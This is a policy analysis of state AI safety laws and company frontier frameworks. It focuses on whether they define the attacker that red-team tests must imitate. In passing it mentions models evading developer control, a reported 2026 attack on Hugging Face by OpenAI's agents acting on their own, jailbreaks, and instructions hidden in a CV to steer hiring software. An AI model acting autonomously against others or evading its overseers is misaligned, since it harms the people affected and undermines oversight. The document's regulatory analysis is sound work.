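*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations the state released on 18 November. Under them, the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would have to undergo independent safety testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its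 own successors.

The proposal would create California's first general duty to test AI models for safety, rather than just describe how one assesses them. The Governor's summary doesn't describe the attacker that testers should imitate. If the legislature adopted the proposal in those words, developers would have to submit to testing, but someone would still need to decide whether testers should imitate, for example, a student or a spy. The baseline standards are the natural place to specify this.

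The Carnegie Endowment's November report, *Trust but Verify*, with Scott Singer as lead writer, is about how to make SB 53 work. It presents the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since companies disclose their practices and the state learns from them. It treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as one of the main choices California still has to make. Its summary doesn't single out the attacker, but that would be a good place to add detail, because the state can't compare two companies' results without knowing whom each tested against.

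Any change will fall to Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he has promised to move quickly on legislation then. California laws usually take effect the January after they are signed, as Moses explains, and an earlier start generally needs a two-thirds vote or a special route such as the budget. Without either, a law signed in 2027 would apply from January 2028, and until then each large developer in California can still decide which attacker to test against.

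## What does New York's RAISE Act require?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large frontier developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, much as California's SB 53 does. It does not require red-teaming or specify an attacker. An earlier version, S6953-B, came closer to doing both. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and signed the replacement, S8828, on 27 March 2026.

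### Three versions

Assembly member Alex Bores introduced the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 5 March. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a Senate bill with the same title, S6953, on 27 March. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, report that both houses passed an amended version on 12 June. The table compares three texts: Gounardes's original bill; the version Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025); and its replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

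| Subject | S6953, March 2025 | S6953-B, signed December 2025 | S8828, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Plan | Safety and security protocol | The same | Frontier AI framework |
| Tests | Detailed procedure covering misuse, modification and combination with other software | Also covers extra computing power and evasion of control | No mention of tests |
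| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | The same | None required |
| Attackers named | "Sophisticated actors" | The same | "Internal or external parties" |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | The same | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year | None | None |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

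Legislators cut parts of the bill before the governor did. An intermediate State Senate draft, S6953-A, widened the testing clause and still contained the audits and the whistleblower protections, but legislators removed both before the bill passed.

### The tests in S6953-B

Under S6953-B, a large developer had to "implement" a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to detail a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through a model's own criminal conduct. Implementing the protocol presumably means running the tests. If so, S6953-B required testing, which neither Executive Order 14110 nor SB 53 clearly did.

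The procedure also had to evaluate whether the model could do any of the following in a way that increased the risk:

- be misused;
- be modified;
- run with more computing power;
- evade the control of its developer or user;
- be combined with other software;
- be used to create another frontier model.

Several items on the list describe access or tools an attacker might have. Someone who can modify a model has either fine-tuning access or the weights, so a developer that tested only its public chatbot would not have covered the whole list. "Combined with other software" covers an attacker who connects the model to hacking tools or laboratory programs. In the item on evading control, the model itself is the attacker.

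The item on computing power concerns the attacker's resources. Someone with more computing power can run the model many times and keep the best answer, so small chances of success add up, as they do with repeated attempts to get past a safeguard. A model that solves a step in a weapons project 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent runs. A developer therefore can't test for "increased computational resources" without deciding how large the increase is, and S6953-B did not give a figure.

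It also didn't specify the tester's or attacker's skill, money, time or knowledge of the safeguards, or when testing may stop. A company could, for example, give three contractors a copy of its model that they can fine-tune, ten times the usual computing power and a set of common hacking tools. The contractors might spend two days trying to misuse the model, and a colleague might run separate tests for loss of control and for building other models. The company could describe all this in detail and cover every item on the list, even though few serious attackers resemble three people working for two days.

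The rule on records might have exposed such a test. Developers had to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. Like the reproducibility clause in California's July draft, this would have meant recording the testers' skill, access and time. But developers did not have to publish these records. The Attorney General could demand a nearly unredacted copy of the protocol, but the bill gave no express right to see the test records. Like NIST's draft guidance on misuse, the rule also covered the red team's time and resources but not the attacker's.

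The ban on deployment gave legal consequences to a developer's choice of which attacker to test against. A developer could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction as well as a penalty. To decide whether a risk was unreasonable, a judge would have had to consider who was likely to misuse the model and how capable they were. The developer's own choice of attacker would have been evidence, but the judge could have rejected it. Court decisions might gradually have defined the attacker, but developers would have learned the definition only after somebody had been sued.

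### "Sophisticated actors"

The phrase "sophisticated actors" appeared in a clause on cybersecurity, separate from the one on testing. The cybersecurity clause required a protocol to describe reasonable protections that would reduce the risk of unauthorised access to a model, or misuse of it, including by such actors.

The RAISE Act's clause on "sophisticated" actors went further than SB 53, whose "internal or external parties" could all be amateurs. A New York protocol that dealt only with amateurs would not have met the clause. The clause also covered misuse, so it applied to people who wanted a model's help as well as those who wanted to steal it. But it did not define "sophisticated" or require anyone to test the protections against such people. A developer could have described defences against spies and then tested them on students. Order 14110 had also separated sophisticated attackers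 from testing, since it mentioned "sophisticated threats" in a clause on protecting the training process.

Another clause in S6953-B pulled in the opposite direction. Harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor" counted against the developer only if three conditions held:

1. The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
2. The person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities.
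3. A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

The second condition is hard to reconcile with planning for sophisticated actors. A developer might foresee that a well-funded group could use its model to make a weapon, yet think this unlikely in any given year. It could then argue that its tests need not cover such a group, because the attack would not be a probable consequence of releasing the model. One could reply that legislators mentioned sophisticated actors because they expected developers to plan for them.

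The March text had a condition better suited to this purpose, which counted the harm if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely" for the person to inflict it. Uplift studies measure something close to this, so a developer applying the condition would have had to think about particular kinds of attacker.

### The governor's reason

Hochul used a New York practice called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill after legislators agree to change it. In her approval message, which Berman and Oberfield quote, she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She described the agreed changes as clarifications, including "standardized criteria" for developers' frameworks.

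Much of S6953-B was vague. It required developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards and "reasonable" protections and to avoid "unreasonable" risk, but it defined none of these words. It also left "sophisticated actors" undefined. A company could have released a model in good faith and then learned in court that it owed $10 million.

But S8828 repealed those duties instead of making them more specific. It also repealed the testing clause and the rule on test records, which were among the more specific parts of the bill. Legislators could have answered the governor's objection by defining an unreasonable risk or listing the attackers a test had to cover. The March text had required each protocol to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. Legislators dropped that requirement before they passed the bill, and S8828 did not restore it.

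The wish to match California probably explains the changes better. City & State (2025) reported that Hochul opened the negotiations with a complete rewrite that was nearly identical to California's SB 53. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result because it reduced differences between the states' rules. Berman and Oberfield attribute the governor's approach to pressure from technology companies and others, and conclude that the New York law goes no further in substance than California's. Matching the rules helps companies, which can write one framework for both states. It also meant that New York adopted a text from which California's lawmakers had already removed the testing procedures.

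S8828 adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk and its ten framework items with few changes. The most interesting change is in the sentence that introduces the items, where a developer now "describes in detail" how it "handles" each one instead of describing how it "approaches" each one.

The act requires a detailed account of, among other things, how a developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous. This gives New York's Attorney General an argument that California's lacks. If a company's threshold is "meaningful help to a beginner", the Attorney General could argue that the account should explain what a beginner is and how the company tested the model's help to one. The company could reply that a detailed account of its scoring and review procedures is enough, because the act doesn't list the attacker among the things to describe. Both readings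 are reasonable, and a court might be reluctant to penalise a company for omitting something that the legislature had left out. S8828 does not use the words "test", "misuse" or "sophisticated".

### Eight days in March

S6953-B was to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. S8828, introduced on 8 January, moved the date to 1 January 2027, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March. The section changing the date took effect on signing and was not expressly retroactive.

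Based on the wording of the two texts, S6953-B appears to have been in force for eight days. A large developer that released a new frontier model during that time would have needed a safety and security protocol with a detailed testing procedure, and records that let others repeat its tests. This was probably the only time a US state law has required these of AI developers. Enforcement was always unlikely because the governor and the legislature had agreed in December to replace the bill.

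### What New York adds to California's law

S8828 creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The office is now called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). Large frontier developers each pay a proportionate share of its costs.

A large frontier developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with the office, and it must renew the statement at least every two years. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. These requirements don't concern testing, but they give the office a contact for questions about tests.

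Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has. Berman and Oberfield note that an effort to extend the deadline to up to 15 days failed.

The faster reports will cover few events, because S8828 uses essentially California's definition of a critical safety incident. California found that the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell outside that definition. S6953-B would probably have covered the attack, because its "safety incidents" included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

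S6953-B's definition also included unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of its safeguards, on the same condition. Reports of those events would have given the state information about real attackers, such as their skill and how long they took to get past the safeguards. Under S8828, a criminal's successful jailbreak is reportable only if it leads to catastrophic harm or fits one of the other narrow categories.

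The office has somewhat more control than California's over reports on models that companies use internally. Large developers must send it confidential summaries of their risk assessments every three months, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. From 2028 it will publish an annual report that can recommend changes to any part of the act. California's Department of Technology is required to advise only on which models and developers its law should cover, so New York's office is better placed to recommend an attacker specification.

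### Could the office make developers publish their attacker?

Section 1429 of S8828 lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed", a power that no California agency has under SB 53. The office "may consider" additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's examples, which are not exhaustive, are information after an incident, the sharing of plans and protocols, and the delivery of frameworks to the office.

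A rule under this section might require each large developer to publish, for every assessment of misuse, the assumed attacker's skill, budget, time, knowledge and access, along with the point at which the testers stopped. The case for allowing such a rule is fairly strong, because the section describes publication requirements and its examples don't limit what the office can ask for. The legislature also found that some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient, and that "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" were necessary. Publishing the assumptions about the attacker would serve that purpose by making companies' results easier to compare. The office could also present the rule as an explanation of what "in detail" means.

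The office can probably impose the requirements it "may consider", although a developer could object that this wording is weaker than "may require". The preceding sentence of the statute authorises rules, and a power to consider requirements that the office could never impose would be pointless.

Developers have a better objection based on the act's history. The legislature passed a detailed testing clause and then repealed it, so a developer could claim that the office was restoring the clause by rule. New York courts do stop agencies from making policy that belongs to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down an agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the subject. But section 1429 of the RAISE Act expressly mentions new publication requirements, so a rule requiring developers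 only to disclose their assumptions would probably survive.

It is much more doubtful that the office could require companies to test against a particular attacker. The act does not require any particular test, so it is hard to see which provision the office would be implementing if it told companies to imitate a funded team that has the model's weights. The office could probably make a company disclose that it tested only against beginners, which few companies would like to publish, but it couldn't make the company test against anyone else.

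Developers could also try to redact the details, since S8828 allows this on the same grounds as SB 53. The office could avoid much of the dispute over redactions by requiring developers to publish broad categories and submit the full specification confidentially. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that an existing platform for financial regulators could carry confidential AI safety reports between states. If New York collected attacker specifications, other states might be able to see them through that platform.

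The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which, read literally, could also let the office ask about the assumed attacker on the registration form. But everything the act lists for the statement concerns who the company is and how to reach it, so a court would probably expect any other questions to be of the same kind.

### Preparations for January 2027

The office is still small. Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gilman is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. At the same event, Hochul suggested the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI models.

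DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, which Cristy Phillips will lead. Its staff will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, give technical help to other investigators and propose new policies, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). They will also help enforce laws on chatbots and intimate images, so they will have to divide their time between that work and frontier models.

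Technical staff would be useful in cases about misleading statements, because someone has to judge whether a company's testers resembled the attackers the company claims to withstand. S8828 does not itself protect whistleblowers, but Spangler reports that in September James's office told technology workers about a portal for whistleblowers.

News coverage of these preparations describes registration and incident reporting, but no proposed rules under section 1429. With so little time left, developers will probably write their first New York frameworks without a rule on attackers. Researchers may eventually help the office write one. On 10 November Hochul also launched a state research centre whose topics include whether people can manipulate AI systems, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026).

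At the end of October, Gounardes and Assembly member Jordan Wright introduced a stronger bill, the "RAISE Act 2.0", which StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) summarises. It would cover frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. That would include a well-funded company with no products yet, which S6953-B's spending test would have covered but S8828's revenue test does not. The bill would also let the Attorney General ask a court to restrict a model's deployment, a power similar to the one that S8828 removed.

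The bill would also require state-licensed examiners to evaluate companies' safety practices and risk assessments. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told StateScoop that outside researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack got only a few days and limited access to company information. With more time and access, examiners could ask whether the attacker in a company's risk assessment was realistic. StateScoop's article does not mention any attacker that examiners would have to consider, so the examiners or the office that licenses them may have to choose one. If legislators do not pass the bill before New York's two-year session ends in December 2026, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when the first RAISE Act takes effect.

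## Which other state laws mention red-teaming or audits?

Laws in Texas, Colorado and Illinois mention red-teaming or audits, but none specifies an attacker. Texas and Colorado made red-teaming a legal defence, so a company that discovers its own violation by testing can avoid a penalty. The Texas defence is in force, but Colorado has replaced the law that contained its version, with effect from 1 January 2027. Illinois will instead require the largest developers there to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

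### Texas: protection for finding a violation

Governor Greg Abbott signed the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) on 22 June 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies of any size that do business in Texas or develop or deploy an AI system there. Most of its bans depend on intent. For example, a company may not build a system intended to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully.

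Under section 552.105(e) of the text that the Texas Legislature passed, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The act defines none of these terms, but definitions of adversarial and red-team testing would hardly matter, because "testing" already covers almost anything and could include an employee informally trying out a chatbot.

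A company can also earn the defence through feedback, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through an internal review. If it relies on internal review, it must substantially comply with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. The other routes have no quality condition, so a customer complaint that reveals a violation protects a company as well as expert testing that reveals the same violation.

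The same section also protects a company when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. This removes most of the cases that involve an attacker, such as a customer who jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a robbery. The remaining cases mostly involve the company's own intentional conduct, which testers would be more likely to find by imitating ordinary customers than by imitating criminals.

The defence is a little odd, because it applies when a company "discovers" something it must have intended. It makes most sense for large organisations, where executives may not know what a product team has told a model to do.

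Testing qualifies a company for the defence only if it finds the violation, however thorough the testing is. If a chatbot shows the prohibited behaviour in only one conversation out of 500, a company that holds 100 test conversations will probably miss it, but the company qualifies if it happens to find it. A company that tests thoroughly and finds nothing gets no protection from that testing if the Attorney General later finds the violation.

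### A tax chatbot in Dallas

A hypothetical company in Dallas sells a chatbot to people who are behind on their taxes. Before the chatbot goes on sale in March, a manager instructs it to encourage customers to hide income, which is a crime. In May, two employees pose as customers for an afternoon, and the chatbot urges one of them to leave cash earnings off a tax return. The employees report this to the manager's boss.

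If the company deletes the instruction that week, it can still avoid a lawsuit. The Attorney General must give written notice before suing and can't sue if, within 60 days, the company has fixed the violation, documented the fix and changed its internal policies to prevent another. The company could also argue in its defense that its own testing had found the problem.

If the boss ignores the report until the Attorney General's letter arrives in August, the company can still avoid a lawsuit by fixing the chatbot within 60 days. A company that had never tested anything could do the same, so the testing makes no legal difference in this case.

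The defence matters most if the company ignores the letter too. The penalty for a continued violation is $2,000 to $40,000 a day, so 100 days could cost up to $4 million. The company would argue that it isn't liable because it discovered the violation through red-team testing, even though it never fixed it. The wording supports this argument, because the section on notices requires a fix and the defence doesn't mention one. *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, also treats "self-discovery" and the right to cure as separate protections.

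It would be strange, though, if a company could protect itself by finding a violation and then continuing it. The Attorney General could point out that the act penalises companies that fail to cure violations and requires courts to read it broadly to protect people from known risks. A judge might well require some attempt at a fix. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction, arguing that a defence against being "found liable" doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to change its chatbot.

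### Colorado: finding it and fixing it

Colorado's SB 24-205, which the Colorado General Assembly (2024) passed a year before the Texas act, dealt with discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire. Its defence was harder to earn:

| Question | Texas | Colorado, 2024 act |
|---|---|---|
| What must the company do? | Discover the violation | Discover and cure it |
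| What counts as red-teaming? | No definition | Red-teaming as NIST defines or uses the term |
| What else must a company that red-teams do? | Nothing | Comply with a recognised framework for managing AI risk |
| Does feedback count? | Yes, from anyone who believes there is a violation | Yes, if the company encouraged users or deployers to give it |
| Who has to prove the defence? | Not stated | The company |

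The reference to NIST does not point to a single definition of red-teaming. The definition in NIST's security glossary requires an attacker, but NIST's draft guidance on misuse uses the wider definition from Executive Order 14110. Colorado accepted the term as NIST "defined or used" it, so a company could probably have relied on either meaning.

The wider one suits discrimination testing better, because a bank can check whether its loan software treats older applicants unfairly without imitating an attacker. A test could include an attacker, such as a job applicant who hides instructions to the hiring software in a CV, but this would mostly reveal a security flaw rather than discrimination.

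A brief test could have met the Colorado definition if it had some structure and helped the company find a violation. The defence's other conditions did more to exclude careless companies. One way to meet them was to comply with both NIST's general AI risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which takes far more work than a brief test. The act also let the Attorney General make rules on what the defence required, which could have included a minimum amount of testing and perhaps a list of attackers for cases where the attacker mattered.

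Companies had little chance to use the defence. Lawmakers postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block the act, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act on 27 April. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May.

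The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the red-teaming defence. Until 2030, if a violation seems fixable, the Attorney General must instead give the company 60 days to fix it before suing, no matter how the company found it. Most of the new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the old defence appears to remain on the statute book in December 2026, but it is of little use while the state can't bring the cases in which a company would plead it.

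The new act may slightly discourage testing. Developers must tell the businesses that use their systems about "known" limitations and harmful uses, so testing less leaves them with less to disclose. The Attorney General can also skip the 60 days if a company broke the law knowingly. If a red team finds a serious limitation and the developer leaves it out of the documentation, the red team's report could prove that the omission was deliberate.

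### Illinois: an audit of the developer's own plan

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as it is formally called, uses California's definitions of a large frontier developer and of catastrophic risk. It phases in its duties:

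- From 1 January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. Reports on new models and on critical safety incidents also begin when the act takes effect that day.
- From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an auditor every year.
- From 1 January 2029, the agency must publish an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

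Illinois requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" the same ten matters as in California. New York's wording is stronger because it requires a description "in detail". The Illinois act doesn't mention red-teaming, and a framework doesn't have to describe the attacker.

Illinois's audit requirement is new. California's laws on auditors don't require a developer to hire one, but an Illinois developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. It compares the audit to one in South Carolina's law on online services for children.

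The auditor must have experience working with specialists in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

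The act asks for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and none of those requirements concerns which attacker to imitate. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing for biological risk with people who have no laboratory training. The auditor can check the participants' CVs, confirm that the tests took place and see whether anyone reviewed the results before release. If these checks pass, the developer has complied, even if no virologist ever tried to misuse the model. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, likewise describes a "relatively modest" audit that doesn't evaluate a model's capability or whether its safeguards are adequate.

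The act's section on federal equivalents gives some support for a broader audit, but it seems too slight a basis for an auditor to reject a developer's choice of attacker. The section lets a developer comply through federal rules instead, if the state designates them as equivalent, and those rules must require audits of the developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". This phrase could suggest that legislators expected Illinois auditors to examine the assessments themselves, but it describes what the federal rules must require.

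The ban on misleading statements is more useful to the auditor because it is in the section that the auditor checks and covers what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk. An auditor who reads the unredacted records could notice that a company has exaggerated which attackers its model resists. The auditor still couldn't require a harder test, and a company that admitted to testing only with students would have no misleading statement to correct.

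The audit gives company lawyers another reason to prefer vague promises, such as "appropriate expert testing". But the act requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, and accountants' professional standards generally call for objective, measurable criteria. An auditor might refuse to certify that testing was "appropriate" until the company had defined the word.

Finding auditors may be hard. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there are no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods for auditing the safety of frontier models. This objection applies more to judging whether a model is safe than to checking whether a company kept its promises, which is much closer to ordinary auditing. CPA Practice Advisor's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* notes that the big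 accounting firms know how to check a company against a stated framework but still have to add knowledge of frontier models to their methods. Specialist AI laboratories have that knowledge, but many have research ties to the developers. The act bars only financial interests, so some of these laboratories may still qualify, and they would be more likely than accounting firms to notice when a test assumes an unrealistic attacker.

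### Incentives to test

In Texas, a company that never red-teams breaks no rule. It has to decide whether possible protection is worth the cost. Suppose it sees a 5% chance that its chatbot violates the act in a way it can't cure, for which the maximum penalty is $200,000, and expects testing to find half of such violations. The defence is then worth at most

0.05 × 0.5 × $200,000 = $5,000

That would pay for a few days of an employee's time but not for a team of specialists. The figure would be higher if a court counted many separate violations. But the defence applies only to the Attorney General's actions under the act. In a private lawsuit over an injury, a red-team report might help prove that the company knew about the danger.

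The Texas defence gives developers even less reason to test whether a model would help a terrorist, because the act doesn't hold them liable for what other people do with their systems.

Illinois, like California and New York, requires developers to publish a plan but lets them decide most of its content. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach on the ground that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. This approach makes it hard for a company to abandon testing it has promised, but it is more lenient toward weak tests than Texas law is. A Texas company gains nothing from a test too weak to find its violation, while an Illinois developer can run the same test every year and pass its audit, as long as its framework promised nothing better.

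Senator Bill Cunningham introduced another Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February. That version would have shielded a developer from liability for critical harms it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The bill's synopsis doesn't mention any requirement to find or fix violations.

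## Whom do developers say they test against?

Developers usually describe attackers by skill or resources, such as a novice with some scientific training or a team with millions of dollars. They rarely publish how long the attacker keeps trying. One of the most detailed descriptions is in a policy that Anthropic calls voluntary, so California could not directly penalise the company for departing from it. Companies' plans to prevent theft of a model's weights often leave out the best-equipped national governments.

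### Which documents the law covers

California's SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its published framework, so it matters which of a company's safety documents is that framework. The introduction to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, designates the document as the company's framework under SB 53. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements.

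Anthropic also has two documents, which cover different risks. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) explains that Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53, while the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) remains voluntary. The compliance framework covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and Anthropic now lists harmful manipulation too. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for people who use a model to hack.

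California can penalise Anthropic for breaking the compliance framework. If Anthropic broke the voluntary policy, the state would probably have to argue that the breach made one of the company's public statements about catastrophic risk misleading.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026) doesn't state whether it is the company's framework under SB 53. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from April 2026, and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* dates from February 2026.

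The table compares four of these documents. The last column shows what each company tells outsiders about its tests, because a reader needs that to judge whether the testers resembled the attacker.

| Document | People who misuse the model | People who steal the weights | What the company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 (voluntary) | For weapons: people with "basic technical backgrounds", and a team with millions of dollars | Opportunistic thieves at the lowest threshold; "top-tier states" only in advice to the whole industry | Threat models, test results, safeguards and how well they work |
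| OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | For weapons: "novice actors" and experts. For hacking: "small organizations" | Insiders; no description of an outside thief | Results of risk assessments and safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | For weapons: "low to medium resourced actors". For hacking and manipulation: no attacker | Insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors" | Test results and plans for safeguards |
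| Meta, version 2, April 2026 | State and non-state actors, with high or low skill | "External or internal threats" | Test methods, including evaluators' time, resources and access |

Amazon and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, had also published frameworks. METR's December 2025 comparison of twelve companies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers both. In its 2025 framework, Amazon set its weapons threshold by the help a model gives someone who isn't a subject expert, and its hacking threshold by the help it gives a moderately skilled attacker. In its own 2025 framework, xAI promised enough security to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Both versions were published before SB 53 took effect.

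### Who counts as a novice

A model reaches the second of OpenAI's three tiers of weapons risk when it gives "novice actors" meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has little or no relevant experience. Biology undergraduates could therefore stand in for OpenAI's novice but would be too skilled to represent the one in the safety case.

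Anthropic's lowest weapons threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A civil engineer would fit this description but might not fit OpenAI's definition, which requires a relevant background.

The companies also make different assumptions about which tools an attacker already has. OpenAI measures a model's help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing the model with the best models available in 2023. The same model would seem to add less under Anthropic's baseline, because an attacker who already has a 2023 chatbot needs less from a new model than one who has only a search engine. Google's baseline is the closest to SB 53,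 which disregards information publicly available from a source other than a foundation model.

Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources instead of skill, but gives no figures for "low to medium" resources. Google might consider the $69 million of the sect Aum Shinrikyo a medium budget, or it might place that sum above the range.

### A well-funded team

The second weapons threshold in Anthropic's voluntary policy comes closer to fully specifying an attacker than anything in the OpenAI or Google frameworks. Anthropic imagines a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The team wants to make a new chemical or biological weapon whose consequences could be as bad as those of COVID-19 or worse, but it doesn't have one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can take that specialist's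 place, from designing the weapon to releasing it.

The description covers the attacker's aim, skill and money. It also identifies what the team doesn't know and would need from the model, which helps a tester choose the right tasks. It leaves out how long the team works and what access it has to the model.

Anthropic's policy describes this team but doesn't commit the company to stopping it. The policy has one column for the company's own plans and another for what the whole industry should do. Under the industry column, a developer should argue that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. In its own column, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses of the model. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry standard unilaterally, because a careful developer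 that paused while others went ahead might leave the world less safe. That is a serious argument, but the attacker described in the threshold is still stronger than the one Anthropic firmly promises to resist.

Anthropic has changed which strong attacker it considers. In March 2025, it added a threshold for help to "moderately resourced state programs", but its July 2026 thresholds refer to a well-funded team instead.

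### Hackers, with and without a description

OpenAI's second tier for hacking covers models that substantially help "small organizations" carry out more attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. The third tier requires little from a human attacker, since the model either finds and exploits serious flaws without human intervention or plans and carries out a new kind of attack when given a general goal.

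The second tier covers people whom SB 53 largely does not cover, such as a gang that supervises each step of a model's cyberattack. The state may therefore be able to enforce OpenAI's promise about a risk that is outside the statute. OpenAI could object that the duty to comply covers only catastrophic risk.

Google's hacking threshold applies when a model gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. The threshold doesn't specify an attacker, although the expected harm depends on who would attempt the attacks. Google's manipulation threshold and OpenAI's equivalent category don't specify one either, and each company describes its own as exploratory.

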